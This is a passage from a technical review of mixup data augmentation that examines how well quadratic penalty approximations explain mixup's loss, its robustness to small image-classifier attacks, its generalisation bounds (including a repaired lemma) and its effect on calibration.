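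Wei and colleagues also tested the expansion on a language model, an LSTM trained on newspaper text with a dropout probability of 0.5. Dropout raised the average training loss by 0.053, and the second-order formula accounted for all but 0.009 of this, or about 83%. This is good evidence that the expansion is accurate for dropout in one model, where the averaging argument applies, but its accuracy for mixup has to be measured separately, for example by training networks on the approximate loss.

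## Whether training on the penalties reproduces mixup

A direct way to check the penalties is to train one network on the mixup loss and another on its quadratic approximation, then compare the two. Both groups that derived an approximation in 2020 ran such tests on small problems, and the two networks' curves were close.

### Logistic regression and a small ReLU network

Zhang, Deng and colleagues trained a logistic regression model and a two-layer ReLU network on the two-moons data. They trained each model once on the exact mixup loss and once on L_std + R1 + R2 + R3, with the same random initialization scheme, and plotted the training and test loss throughout. They concluded that the quadratic approximation is generally very accurate, because the approximate curves ran close to the exact ones for both models.

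The test covers less than that, because R3 is zero for both models. Logistic regression is also an easy case here. No straight line separates two interlocking crescents, so some training points stay on the wrong side, and cross-entropy stops the weights from growing. This keeps the outputs moderate, which is where a second-order expansion works best, as in the two-point example.

Another weakness is that Zhang, Deng and colleagues computed each model's loss with the formula used to train it, so their plots compare one network's approximate loss with another's exact loss. These losses can agree even when the networks differ. Scoring both networks with the exact mixup loss would have been more informative.

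### LeNet on CIFAR-10

Carratino and colleagues trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data, once with the exact mixup loss and once with their approximation around the shrunken points. They dropped the curvature term from the approximation because it made training numerically unstable, which they attributed to the term not being convex. This can happen in the two-class case, where the term multiplies the prediction error by the curvature. If the shrunken label is 0.875 and the network predicts 0.9, the error is positive, so the loss keeps falling as the curvature at that point becomes more negative, and nothing in the formula limits this.

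Without the curvature term, the two LeNets had similar training loss, test loss and test accuracy. This comparison is stronger than the one on the two moons because test loss and accuracy mean the same thing for both networks. Like mixup, the approximate version made less confident predictions on test images than ordinary training did.

Carratino and colleagues then measured the penalty terms on networks trained in three ways: with mixup, with the standard loss, and on the shrunken inputs and labels without noise. The mixup network had the smallest penalties but not the smallest loss on the shrunken data. They interpreted this as a trade-off between fitting the data and keeping the penalties low. The result shows that mixup lowers the penalties, but it can't show that mixup lowers nothing else, since the measurements could come out the same even if the formula were missing important terms.

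A second test used 300 two-moons points, half for training, with 20% of the training labels flipped. The model was logistic regression on 1,000 random cosine features of the input, so training is convex in the weights but the output is a curved function of the input. The cosines have a typical wavelength of about half a unit, and the data are about three units across. Many mixup steps therefore span much of a wavelength, which makes a Taylor expansion harder here than for logistic regression on the raw inputs. Carratino and colleagues report behaviour here similar to that on their image data.

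None of these tests involves a residual network or a transformer, the kinds of network that people usually train with mixup.

### A floor under the mixup loss

The mixup loss has a minimum value that the penalties don't reproduce. When a blend contains two classes in proportions λ and 1−λ, its cross-entropy can't fall below the entropy of its label, −λ log λ − (1−λ) log(1−λ), which averages 1/2 when λ is uniform (α = 1). With C balanced classes, a fraction (C−1)/C of pairs join different classes, so the mixup loss at α = 1 is at least (C−1)/(2C). *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proves this bound, which is 0.25 for two classes and 0.45 for ten.

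The approximation at the original points has no such lower bound. If a network is flat and very confident around every training point, its standard loss and its penalties are both close to zero. Even a straight line can bring both close to zero. The table again uses the two-point example, with points at −1 and 1, f(x) = sx, cross-entropy and α = 1.

| Slope s | Exact mixup loss | Expansion at the original points | Expansion at the shrunken points |
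| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.320 | 0.276 | 0.316 |
| 3.5 | 0.274 | 0.122 | 0.256 |
| 5 | 0.293 | 0.046 | 0.261 |
| 8 | 0.385 | 0.005 | 0.344 |

The exact loss is lowest at a slope s of about 3.5. The expansion at the original points keeps falling as s increases, because its derivative, −(1−p)[2/3 + s²p(2p−1)/6], is negative for every positive s. Here p is the predicted probability of the correct label. Training on R1 and R2 would therefore make the line steeper indefinitely, as ordinary training does. The expansion at the shrunken points has its minimum at about 4.0, which is closer to the exact value.

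That success depends on the network being a line. In a flexible network, the value and slope can vary independently at each shrunken point. Suppose the logits at the two shrunken points are −5 and 5, and the slope at both is 75, with no curvature. The second view's formula then gives −1.33, although no network can have a mixup loss below 0.25. When predictions are this confident, a steeper slope in the direction of the labels lowers the formula's value, and almost nothing in the formula offsets this. More confidence and a steeper slope can therefore lower the value without limit.

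So the match on CIFAR-10 is evidence only that the approximation was good enough to guide training in the region a LeNet reaches from an ordinary initialization, within 200 epochs and with weight decay keeping its weights small. A larger network or a longer run could leave that region.

### The geometry of the last layer

Another way to compare networks is by their features, the list of numbers that the final linear layer receives. This layer has one weight vector per class, and the logit for a class is the dot product of that vector with the features. Late in ordinary training, the features of all examples in a class gather around one point. These points are equally far from the origin and from each other, so with three classes they form an equilateral triangle. Each point lies in the direction of its class's weight vector. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this pattern in 2020 and named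 it neural collapse.

Fisher, Meng and Papyan (2024), in *Pushing Boundaries*, looked for a similar pattern under mixup. They trained a wide residual network and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and FashionMNIST, mostly with α = 1, then projected each network's features for blended training images from three random classes onto a plane. Blends of two images from the same class gathered at that class's corner, whatever the value of λ. Blends of different classes formed narrow channels along the decision boundary, and those with λ near 1/2 were packed more densely in the middle of the channel. For a network trained without mixup, the same kind of blends left the area between the corners noisy.

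Cross-entropy causes the crowding in the middle. The best difference between the two classes' logits is log(λ/(1−λ)), which changes about 25 times as fast near λ = 0.01 as near λ = 1/2. Evenly spread values of λ therefore produce features that bunch in the middle. With squared error, the best output is λ itself, and Fisher and colleagues found features that were simple weighted averages of the class points.

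The penalties fit the squared-error result, because the second view's target is the slope of a linear fit. They don't reproduce the cross-entropy pattern, because a channel is a curve over the whole range of λ, and the penalties contain only the value, slope and curvature of the output at one place near each end. The first view also doesn't distinguish same-class pairs from different-class pairs. The matrix S_i in R2 averages over all partners, so a slope towards an image of the same class is penalized as much as an equal slope towards an image of another class. In the trained networks, the features stay in place for same-class pairs but move the length of a channel for different-class pairs.

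Fisher and colleagues explain the geometry without derivatives. They treat the feature of every blended label as a free variable, add weight decay, and assume that the final layer's weight vectors are already equally spaced. Under these assumptions, they prove that the best same-class features don't depend on λ and that the best different-class features are combinations of the two classes' weight vectors. The inputs don't appear in this model. The account is also incomplete, because its channels form a hexagon, while those measured on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST were longer in the middle. Fixing the final layer in the equally spaced arrangement from the start brought the trained network closer to the hexagon, and it still reached 97.35% test accuracy.

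One of their checks is directly relevant to the two-moons and LeNet tests. Stretching the ideal features in the middle of the channels until they resembled the real ones raised the loss only slightly. Visibly different features can therefore have almost the same mixup loss, so close loss curves are weak evidence that two networks compute the same function.

The pattern also doesn't guarantee better accuracy. Mixup raised the transformer's CIFAR-10 accuracy from 86.92% to 92.56% but lowered the residual network's FashionMNIST accuracy from 95.10% to 94.21%.

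### Very long training

Liu and colleagues trained networks with mixup for much longer than usual. On CIFAR-10 without other augmentation, a ResNet-18's test accuracy began to fall after about 200 epochs and kept falling up to 1,600, even as the mixup loss on the training data continued to decrease. Ordinary training showed no such decline, though mixup did better for roughly the first 400 epochs. The same U-shaped curve of test error appeared with ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, with VGG16 on CIFAR-10, and with squared error in place of cross-entropy. On the full SVHN set of house-number photographs, ordinary training also got worse when it ran too long, so the contrast is less clear there.

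The turn came earlier with fewer training images and later with ordinary augmentation. To study it with random crops and flips, Liu and colleagues trained on only a tenth of the CIFAR images for up to 7,000 passes. Typical training with augmentation probably stops before the turn.

Their explanation is that blended labels are partly wrong. If the true labelling function isn't linear, the average of two labels differs from the true label of the blend. (Their theorem on how often this happens needs a repair. It compares the most probable class under the mixed label with the true most probable class, and bounds the chance of a mismatch by the distance between the two sets of probabilities. With true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and mixed ones of 0.6 and 0.4, that distance is 0.3, but the most probable class is the same. The bound does hold for labels drawn at random from the two sets.)

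They then analyse gradient descent for least squares on fixed features. Along each independent direction, a weight that starts at w₀ moves as

w(t) = w* + (w₀ − w*)e^(−ct) + z(1 − e^(−ct)),

where w* is the value that the true labels would give, z is the shift that the label errors cause, and c sets the speed. Let w₀ = 0, w* = 1 and z = 0.3. The weight climbs towards 1.3 and passes the correct value of 1 on the way, so the error first drops to zero and then grows. With z = −0.3, it climbs to 0.7 and the error falls all the way. Label errors can thus produce a U-shape but don't have to. The paper's theorem gives an upper bound on the test error that falls and then rises, and the error itself need not follow its bound.

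Experiments support the explanation better than the theorem does. In a small regression problem with 20 training points, the turn came earlier as a fixed λ approached 1/2, where the label errors are largest. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, switching from mixup to ordinary training at a suitable time prevented the decline. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights never went to zero during mixup training but vanished soon after the switch, so the network may have already learned what it could from the original images.

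The penalties account for one part of this, which is that the true function doesn't have the lowest mixup loss. Suppose the true function is x², the training points are at 0 and 1, and the network has learned x² exactly. Under squared error at α = 1, the blends of the two points have an average mixup loss of 1/60, because the blended labels lie on a straight line and x² is curved. At second order, R1 and R3 are zero and R2 is 1/6. The single-label squared error exceeds the mixup loss by a constant 1/12, and subtracting that from R2 leaves 1/12. The approximation therefore penalizes a correct curved function, but the penalty is five times too large. For other values of α, the factor is between four and six.

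The penalties don't by themselves explain when the decline begins, because they rewrite the loss, and the loss function is the same at pass 200 as at pass 1,600. Whether a network trained on the penalties would show the same decline remains open, since the LeNet test stopped at 200 passes. Weakening mixup delays the decline but may not prevent it. When Liu and colleagues trained on the standard loss plus 0.1 times the mixup loss, which cuts the weights on R1, R2 and R3 to an eleventh of their usual share, the decline still occurred, but later. With a factor of 2, the results were nearly the same as for plain mixup.

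Although some measures got worse, accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images with strong added Gaussian noise kept improving as mixup training continued. A falling gradient penalty would have this effect, but Liu and colleagues did not measure the penalty.

### Data sets that separate the losses

The test needing the least compute would use the three points on a line from Chidambaram and colleagues, where mixup with a large α misclassifies the middle point. A model can classify all three points correctly with almost no penalty, so training on the penalties should get the middle point right. The same paper notes that mixup fails on similar data sets even at α = 1.

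Another small example has class 1 at (0, 1) and (0, −1) and class 2 at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The segment between the class 1 points crosses the segment between the class 2 points at the origin. The best prediction for mixup is class 1 along the vertical segment and class 2 along the horizontal one. No continuous network can match this prediction because it jumps at the origin, whereas standard training always has a continuous solution on a finite data set. A formula built from derivatives at the training points cannot reflect this conflict, because the origin is one unit away from each of them.

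Real images rarely produce such conflicts, and the penalty formula does rather well on them. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that if no training point lies on a segment with an endpoint in another class, the best mixup classifier is correct and continuous at every training point. They also found that ResNet-18 learned the original MNIST and CIFAR images at about the same rate with mixup as without it, even at α = 1024. This is surprising, since random pairing yields on average only one unmixed image per pass. They prove that the midpoints of six or more random points determine the points themselves, but add that this doesn't explain the speed. The penalty formula includes the standard loss at full weight for every α, so one would expect a good fit to the original images. The agreement is partly luck, because at α = 1024 the expansion has to cover steps that are about as long as they ever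 get.

On a two moons dataset with a wider gap, a two-layer network with ordinary training separated the classes almost entirely by their horizontal coordinate. With mixup, at both α = 1 and α = 1024, the boundary curved between the crescents. Plotting the boundary of a network trained on the penalties would show whether the penalties reproduce this effect, and would be a stricter test than comparing loss curves on the same kind of data.

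Chidambaram and colleagues also describe a setting where mixup and standard training agree, a linear classifier on random Gaussian inputs with many more dimensions than examples. For 100 examples, their condition requires more than about 4,700 dimensions. With a probability of at least 98%, both methods then find the same boundary, and every training point lies equally far from it. If the two classes are balanced, the mixup loss depends only on the common size s of the logits and equals the loss in the two-point table. At α = 1, mixup therefore stops at logits of about ±3.5, while ordinary training lets them grow without limit. Training on the expansion at the shrunken points would stop at about ±4.0, and training on the expansion at the original points would not stop.

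## Whether the penalties explain robustness, generalisation and calibration

The penalties were meant to explain why mixup helps, as well as to describe its loss. Zhang, Deng and colleagues use R1 and R2 to prove that mixup limits the damage from adversarial examples and reduces overfitting. Four of the five researchers later wrote a theory of calibration. The robustness result holds, but only for very small attacks. The generalisation result relies on the simplified formula for linear models, which needs correcting. The calibration theory hardly uses the penalties.

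### The adversarial-loss theorems

An adversary moves the input x_i by some δ of length at most η, and chooses δ to raise the loss as much as possible. For two-class cross-entropy, expanding the loss to second order in δ and taking the worst direction gives

ℓ(f_i, y_i) + η·|p_i − y_i|·‖∇f_i‖ + ½η²·p_i(1−p_i)·‖∇f_i‖².

The worst δ points along the input gradient or against it, depending on the label. The two added terms resemble R1 and R2, and the theorems make this resemblance precise as an inequality. Theorem 3.1 covers logistic regression and Theorem 3.3 covers ReLU networks without biases. Both require every training point to be on the correct side of the decision boundary. Their proofs also assume centred inputs, a condition missing from the theorem statements.

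For these models f_i = ∇f_i·x_i, so |f_i| = ‖∇f_i‖·‖x_i‖·r_i, where r_i is the absolute cosine of the angle between the gradient and the input. On correctly classified points, example i contributes E[t]·|p_i − y_i|·|f_i| to R1. This is exactly the adversary's first-order term for an attack of length

η_i = E[t]·r_i·‖x_i‖.

R2 is at least as large as the adversary's second-order term at this η_i, because S_i contains x_i x_iᵀ plus the covariance of the data, and E[t²] is at least E[t]². So the quadratic approximation of the mixup loss is at least as large as that of the adversarial loss.

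To get one radius for all examples, the theorems replace r_i by its smallest value R and ‖x_i‖ by a lower bound c_x√d, where d is now the number of input values. The radius is then R·c_x·E[t]·√d. An attack that changes each input value by at most ε has length at most ε√d, so the result also covers such attacks up to ε = R·c_x·E[t].

In the two-point example with f(x) = 2x and α = 1, the radius is 1/3. The approximate adversarial loss is 0.230, and the approximate mixup loss is 0.276. R1 and the first-order term of the adversarial loss are both 0.079, so the difference comes entirely from R2, which is three times as large as the second-order term of the adversarial loss.

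For logistic regression, the inequality can be proved without a Taylor expansion. In the single-label form, the output on example i's blends averages (1−E[t])·f_i when the inputs are centred. The loss is convex in the output, so its average over the blends is at least its value at this average output. That value equals the worst loss under an attack of length η_i. In the two-point example, the exact losses are 0.320 for mixup and 0.234 for the attack. The argument fails for a ReLU network because the output may not be linear along the segments between examples.

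### How large the radius is

For a linear model, r_i‖x_i‖ equals |f_i|/‖w‖, the distance from x_i to the decision boundary. The theorem therefore covers attacks that move x_i a fraction E[t] of the way to the boundary. This fraction is a seventh at α = 0.2, a third at α = 1 and never more than half, so no such attack can change a prediction. The theorem limits how much these attacks raise the loss, but not how many errors a larger attack would cause.

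The number of errors a model makes under attack depends on where its decision boundary lies, and mixup does not necessarily move that boundary. In the high-dimensional linear setting of Chidambaram and colleagues, mixup and ordinary training find the same boundary, so a given attack causes the same number of errors in both models, even though the theorem applies there.

The radius also depends on the trained network through R. As noted under the first view, mixup doesn't stop a network from becoming very sensitive to a pixel that is black in every training image, and an attacker can exploit this. The theorem still holds because that sensitivity makes the gradient less aligned with the inputs, which lowers R and shrinks the radius.

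Zhang, Deng and colleagues measured R on 100 random points in ten dimensions, labelled by a linear rule. For a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 50 units, R rose from 2.27 × 10⁻⁵ before training to 6.11 × 10⁻² afterwards, and r_i was above 0.8 for several points. At α = 1, the final R guarantees a radius of about 2% of the length of the shortest input. They argue that R rises because, once every point is classified correctly, the loss keeps falling only if |f_i| grows, and r_i is a factor of |f_i|. But the gradient's length is also a factor, so |f_i| can grow without r_i growing. In a linear model, for example, scaling up the weights increases |f_i| but doesn't change any r_i.

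Photographs have many more than ten dimensions. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values with a standard deviation of about 0.25 around their means, so a centred image has a length of roughly 14. A common test attack changes every value by 0.03 and so has length 1.7. For the theorem to cover this attack at α = 1, R would have to be at least 0.36 for every training image, about six times the value measured on the synthetic points.

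The smallest cosine is a pessimistic measure, since one bad example sets it. For logistic regression, Theorem 3.2 replaces it with a constant that doesn't shrink as the data set grows. The theorem assumes that a fixed fraction of inputs have a cosine above some threshold for every possible minimiser. The new radius is still proportional to E[t] and to that threshold.

### One step and many steps

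The best-known single-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes the input gradient once and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. PGD has no advantage over FGSM against a linear model, because the gradient has the same direction everywhere. Its advantage against a network comes from how the gradient changes near the input, which the theorems do not account for because they use only the gradient at x_i and set the Hessian to zero.

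The experiments fit this division. Zhang, Deng and colleagues trained two wide residual networks on SVHN, one with mixup and one without, and attacked 1,000 test images with FGSM only. The mixup network was clearly more accurate under attack. Its λ was drawn from Beta(5, 0.5), which to second order mixes about as much as Beta(0.19, 0.19). Zhang, Deng and colleagues suggest that mixup protects against small attacks, which tend to be single-step, and propose combining it with adversarial training for larger ones. In the original mixup experiments, a ten-step attack defeated both the mixup network and the one trained without it.

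*Manifold Mixup* (2018), which blends the hidden-layer representations of two examples instead of the inputs, reports the same split, with better accuracy than input mixup under FGSM but no significant improvement against PGD. It attributes this to interpolation covering only some of the directions around each example, while a strong attack can search all of them. It also warns about gradient masking, where a defence works only because it makes the gradient less useful to the attacker, which a one-step test such as FGSM can't distinguish from real robustness.

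Later papers have mostly kept to the easier test. *Region Mixup* (2024) tests only against FGSM, on the grounds that iterative attacks are so strong that any gain against them would have little practical relevance. Even FGSM raised error rates sharply in the CIFAR-100 comparison in *S²-FracMix*, where a ResNet-18 trained with each of six mixing methods had 17% to 21% error on clean images and 72.5% to 88.4% under FGSM. *Label Augmentation for Neural Networks Robustness* (2024) uses both FGSM and a 40-step PGD attack. In it, Amerehi and Healy write that data augmentation makes networks more robust to common corruptions but typically falls short against adversarial changes.

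### The generalisation bound

For generalised linear models, the lemma described in the first view (Lemma 3.3) replaces the three penalties with a single multiple of wᵀΣw, weighted by the average of h″ and by E[(1−λ)²/λ²]. Zhang, Deng and colleagues then ask how flexible a linear model can be if this quantity is small. They measure flexibility by Rademacher complexity, which is how well the best function in a class can match random ±1 labels on n inputs. Let the class contain every w with E[h″(w·x)]·wᵀΣw ≤ γ. Theorem 3.4 bounds its complexity by

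max{(γ/ρ)^(1/4), (γ/ρ)^(1/2)} · √(rank(Σ)/n).

The constant ρ comes from an assumption that h″ isn't too small on average, which holds for cross-entropy if the weights are bounded. The proof rescales the inputs to have unit variance in every direction in which they vary. In these coordinates, the condition on γ limits the length of the weight vector, and the average squared length of an input is the rank of Σ. A standard theorem then converts complexity into a bound on the gap between training loss and expected loss.

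The rank counts the directions in which the data vary. If images have 3,072 pixel values but vary in only 50 directions, the bound uses 50. By contrast, the paper's bound for ridge regression, which penalises ‖w‖², uses the full input dimension.

That comparison is unfair to ridge. The usual bound for weights of length at most W is W·√(average squared input length / n), and the average squared length of centred inputs is the sum of their variances, so it also counts only the directions in which they vary. If each of the 50 directions has variance 1, this average is 50 as well. Rank is also sensitive to faint noise in every pixel, which raises it from 50 to 3,072 without visibly changing the images. With the 50,000 CIFAR training images, √(rank/n) would then be 0.25 before multiplying by the other constants.

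### Repairing the lemma

The bound needs mixup to keep wᵀΣw small, and for that it relies on Lemma 3.3. With λ drawn from Beta(α+1, α), the lemma's coefficient works out to

E[(1−λ)²/λ²] = (α+1)/(α−1) for α > 1,

and it is infinite for α ≤ 1. Above 1 it falls towards 1 as α grows, so the formula makes mixup weaker as the mixing gets stronger. The cause, as the first view explained, is that the proof divides each blend by its own λ.

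Dividing every blend by the same number is allowed. The mean of λ in the single-label form is 1−m = (α+1)/(2α+1), where m = E[t]. Let u = (1−m)w, and let x̌_i be a blend of x_i divided by 1−m. The output w·x̃ is then exactly u·x̌_i, and on centred data x̌_i averages to x_i. The label part of the loss averages out, just as it does for dropout, and leaves

L_mix(w) = L_std(u) + (1/n) Σ_i E[ h(u·x̌_i) − h(u·x_i) ].

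This is exact. The second term is never negative when h is convex, so mixup on a linear model really is ordinary training plus a penalty, but for the reduced weights u. To second order the penalty is

(1/2n) Σ_i h″(u·x_i) · [ a(u·x_i)² + b·uᵀΣu ],

a = α/(2(α+1)²), b = α(2α+1)/(2(α+1)²).

The part with b comes from the random partner. The part with a comes from the variation in x_i's own share of the blend.

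| α | Coefficient in Lemma 3.3 | b | a | a + b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | infinite | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| ∞ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The repaired coefficients are finite for every α, and their sum rises with α as it should. The two formulas agree only in the last row, where λ is always 1/2 and therefore equals its mean. In the two-point example at slope 2, the repaired formula gives 0.307, which is closer to the exact 0.320 than the 0.276 from the first view.

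The original lemma failed the least-squares test. For least squares, h″ = 1 and the average of (u·x_i)² is uᵀΣu, so the penalty is ½·(a + b)·uᵀΣu with a + b = α/(α+1). This shrinks u to 1/(1 + α/(α+1)) = 1−m times the ordinary least-squares solution. But w = u/(1−m), so w is exactly the ordinary solution, and the penalty shrinks u without shrinking w.

One line in the middle of the published proof does divide by the fixed mean, and its coefficient equals b. But that line leaves out the part with a, so the cancellation fails and the slope at α = 1 would be 9% too steep.

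### What survives of the bound

Theorem 3.4 is about a class of functions, so the flaw in Lemma 3.3 doesn't affect it. The repaired penalty is at least b/2 times the quantity that γ limits, so a small mixup penalty still puts u in a class of this kind, now for every α. Since w is (2α+1)/(α+1) times as long as u, the complexity bound for w is larger by the same factor, which is 1.5 at α = 1 and always below 2.

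The inference that mixup generalises better does not hold. In least squares, mixup and ordinary training return the same w, so any bound that holds for one holds for the other. Hanselle and colleagues describe the same fact by writing the mixup loss in terms of w, as the ordinary squared error minus a multiple of the variance of the residuals. The subtracted term acts as what they call a concave bonus, centred on the true weights, rather than the convex penalty one might expect.

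They also show that adding Gaussian noise of strength γ to the blended inputs gives the same solution as adding noise of strength γ/(1−m) to the original ones. Mixup shrinks the data part of the loss but not the ridge penalty from the noise, so it indirectly makes that penalty stronger relative to the data part, by a factor of 1.5 at α = 1. The same algebra applies to weight decay, which is also a ridge penalty. Some of mixup's benefit in ordinary training recipes could therefore come from effectively stronger weight decay, though we can't tell how much from least squares.

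With cross-entropy, mixup changes the solution. Hanselle and colleagues prove this with eight points, four at x = −1 and four at x = 1, where one label in each group of four differs from the other three. Ordinary logistic regression gives a slope of log 3 ≈ 1.099. Between the two positions, the average mixed label follows a straight line, while the model's probability follows a curve that rises too fast, so the best slope under mixup is smaller. At α = 1 it is about 1.087, or 1% lower. In the two-point example, where the classes are separable, ordinary training has no finite solution, while mixup gives a slope of 3.5. For linear models, the effect is therefore tiny when the labels overlap and large when nothing else limits the model's confidence.

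### The hidden-layer version

Zhang, Deng and colleagues extend the bound to a network with one hidden ReLU layer, trained with squared error, when the blending happens in the hidden layer. Lemma 3.4 gives the penalty E[(1−λ)²/λ²]·vᵀΣ_σ v, where v holds the output weights and Σ_σ is the covariance of the hidden units' values. Theorem 3.5 then bounds the generalisation gap by a term of order

√( γ·(rank(Σ_σ) + μᵀΣ_σ⁺μ)/n ),

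where μ is the mean of the hidden values and Σ_σ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse. The dimension that counts is now the number of directions in which the hidden representation varies.

The lemma has the same flaw as Lemma 3.3, and the exact result here is worse for the theory. The output is a linear function of the blended hidden values plus a bias, so fitting it is linear least squares with an intercept, where mixup doesn't change the solution. For any hidden weights, the lowest mixup loss is 1−m times the lowest ordinary loss, so the best hidden weights are the same too. Blending the last hidden layer under squared error therefore leaves the set of best networks unchanged. Any benefit must come from the path training takes, from other penalties such as weight decay, or from settings the theorem doesn't cover (cross-entropy, or blending at an earlier layer).

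### A theory of calibration

*On Mixup Training* first reported that mixup networks are better calibrated. It also found that blending only the inputs did not improve calibration, and concluded that hard labels contribute to overconfidence. In *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2021) sought to explain when the benefit appears.

Their model has two classes, y = ±1, and inputs drawn from a Gaussian with mean yμ and variance σ² in each of d directions. The classifier's weight vector ŵ is the average of y_i x_i over the n training examples, and its log-odds for a new input are 2ŵ·x/σ². The mixup version averages blended labels times blended inputs. Three theorems follow:

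- If d/n lies in a certain range away from zero, some Beta distribution makes mixup better calibrated than the plain classifier.
- If d/n is close enough to zero, mixup with any fixed Beta parameters is worse calibrated.
- The improvement from a small amount of mixing increases with d/n.

A short calculation shows why. The average ŵ equals μ plus noise, and the noise adds about σ²d/n to its squared length without helping it point towards μ. Applying Bayes' rule to the score ŵ·x shows that the classifier's log-odds are too large by a factor of about

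1 + (σ²/‖μ‖²)·(d/n).

The mixup average is (1−m)ŵ plus a term that vanishes when the classes are balanced, so with balanced classes mixup multiplies all the log-odds by 1−m. If ‖μ‖ = σ and there are two examples per dimension, the plain log-odds are 1.5 times too large, and mixup at α = 1 corrects this exactly by multiplying them by 2/3. With a hundred examples per dimension, the plain log-odds are only 1% too large, and the same mixup makes the classifier much less confident than it should be.

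The paper's intuition is that mixup acts as a regulariser and shortens the weight vector, which is all it does in this model. The model is not trained on a loss, and R1, R2 and R3 never appear. Mixup here is the same as temperature scaling with the temperature fixed at 1/(1−m) before any data are seen.

The researchers also trained fully connected networks on both CIFAR datasets at α = 1, with widths from 10 to 3,000 and up to 24 hidden layers. Mixup lowered the calibration error of large networks and sometimes raised it for small ones, which matches the theorems. Another theorem extends the result to test data whose mean has shifted slightly. They found that labelling extra data with the network's own predictions sometimes harms calibration, and that adding mixup at that stage corrects this.

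### The objection from temperature scaling

If mixup only rescales the log-odds, a temperature tuned on held-out data should calibrate the model at least as well. Wang and colleagues compared mixup with ordinary training before and after tuning the temperature. They used four ResNets on four image data sets, which gives 16 comparisons for each value of α.

| α | Mixup better calibrated before tuning | Mixup better calibrated after tuning |
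| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 14 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| 0.5 | 8 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| 1 | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

After temperature tuning, calibration was worse with mixup in 39 of 48 comparisons and tied in two. Six of mixup's seven wins were on CIFAR-100. The differences were often small. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, mixup at α = 1 raised the calibration error from 4.0% to 11.5% before tuning, but only from 0.79% to 0.91% after it. Anyone who already tunes a temperature therefore has little reason to expect mixup to improve calibration, and it usually makes it slightly worse.

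A pure rescaling would have left the tuned error unchanged, so mixup must also do something that one temperature can't undo. The experiments with variants of mixup, described in the second view, point to the softened labels. Wang and colleagues propose to keep the blending and remove the softening. Their method blends the same pair twice, with weights λ₁ and λ₂, and extrapolates from the two outputs to an estimate of the output at the first original image:

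[(1−λ₂)f(x̃₁) − (1−λ₁)f(x̃₂)]/(λ₁ − λ₂).

It then trains this estimate on the original hard label. The extrapolation is exact only if the network is linear along the segment, the condition Guo and colleagues took mixup to impose. The method beat mixup on both accuracy and calibration.

Fisher and colleagues attribute the calibration benefit to the geometry of the last layer. In their account, an ambiguous image lands in the middle of a channel between two class corners, where the network is both less confident and less often right. This explanation depends on the whole segment, so the penalties at its ends can't express it.

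### Work in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly agree that strong mixup makes networks underconfident, but disagree about why. *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration* (2025) finds that confidence drops quickly as α grows. In *Beyond One-Hot Labels*, Luo, Tao and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to the images, arguing that overlaid photographs are so unlike real ones that calibration learned from them doesn't carry over. They instead generate realistic hybrids with a diffusion model, estimate each hybrid's label with CLIP's image encoder, and train with a squared loss. They report better calibration than earlier methods.

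Because these methods change the images, the labels and the loss together, it's hard to tell how much the realism of the images matters. Tests by Wang and colleagues suggest it isn't the whole explanation, since a variant that kept the real images and blended only the labels was still among the badly calibrated ones. A label that doesn't match its image would explain both results.

Hu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, come closest to testing the penalties. They trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with mixup, then again with an explicit penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the blended input. The corrupted images have added noise, blur and similar distortions. All figures are percentages.

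| Training | Accuracy, clean | Calibration error, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Calibration error, corrupted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 94.74 | 3.34 | 75.45 | 17.56 |
| Mixup | 95.60 | 14.03 | 79.25 | 12.44 |
| Mixup with gradient penalty | 96.04 | 7.54 | 80.75 | 7.25 |

Mixup made calibration much worse on clean images and better on corrupted ones, where ordinary networks are badly overconfident. Adding an explicit gradient penalty then cut both calibration errors by more than 40%. If mixup made networks underconfident because its own gradient penalty, R2, was too strong, a further gradient penalty should have made the problem worse. The two penalties aren't identical, because the explicit one also contains the prediction error on the blend, and a network can reduce that penalty by matching the blended labels more closely. Still, the result fits better with the softened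 labels causing the underconfidence.

*Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) trained student networks on CIFAR-100 to imitate larger teachers on mixup blends. When the teacher was accurate but overconfident, as with a ResNet152V2, the student kept its accuracy and was better calibrated. When the teacher was already well calibrated, as with ConvNeXt-Large, the student matched it. Here the softened targets come from a teacher that has seen the blended image, not from the mixing weight alone. The blending did not make a well-calibrated model underconfident.
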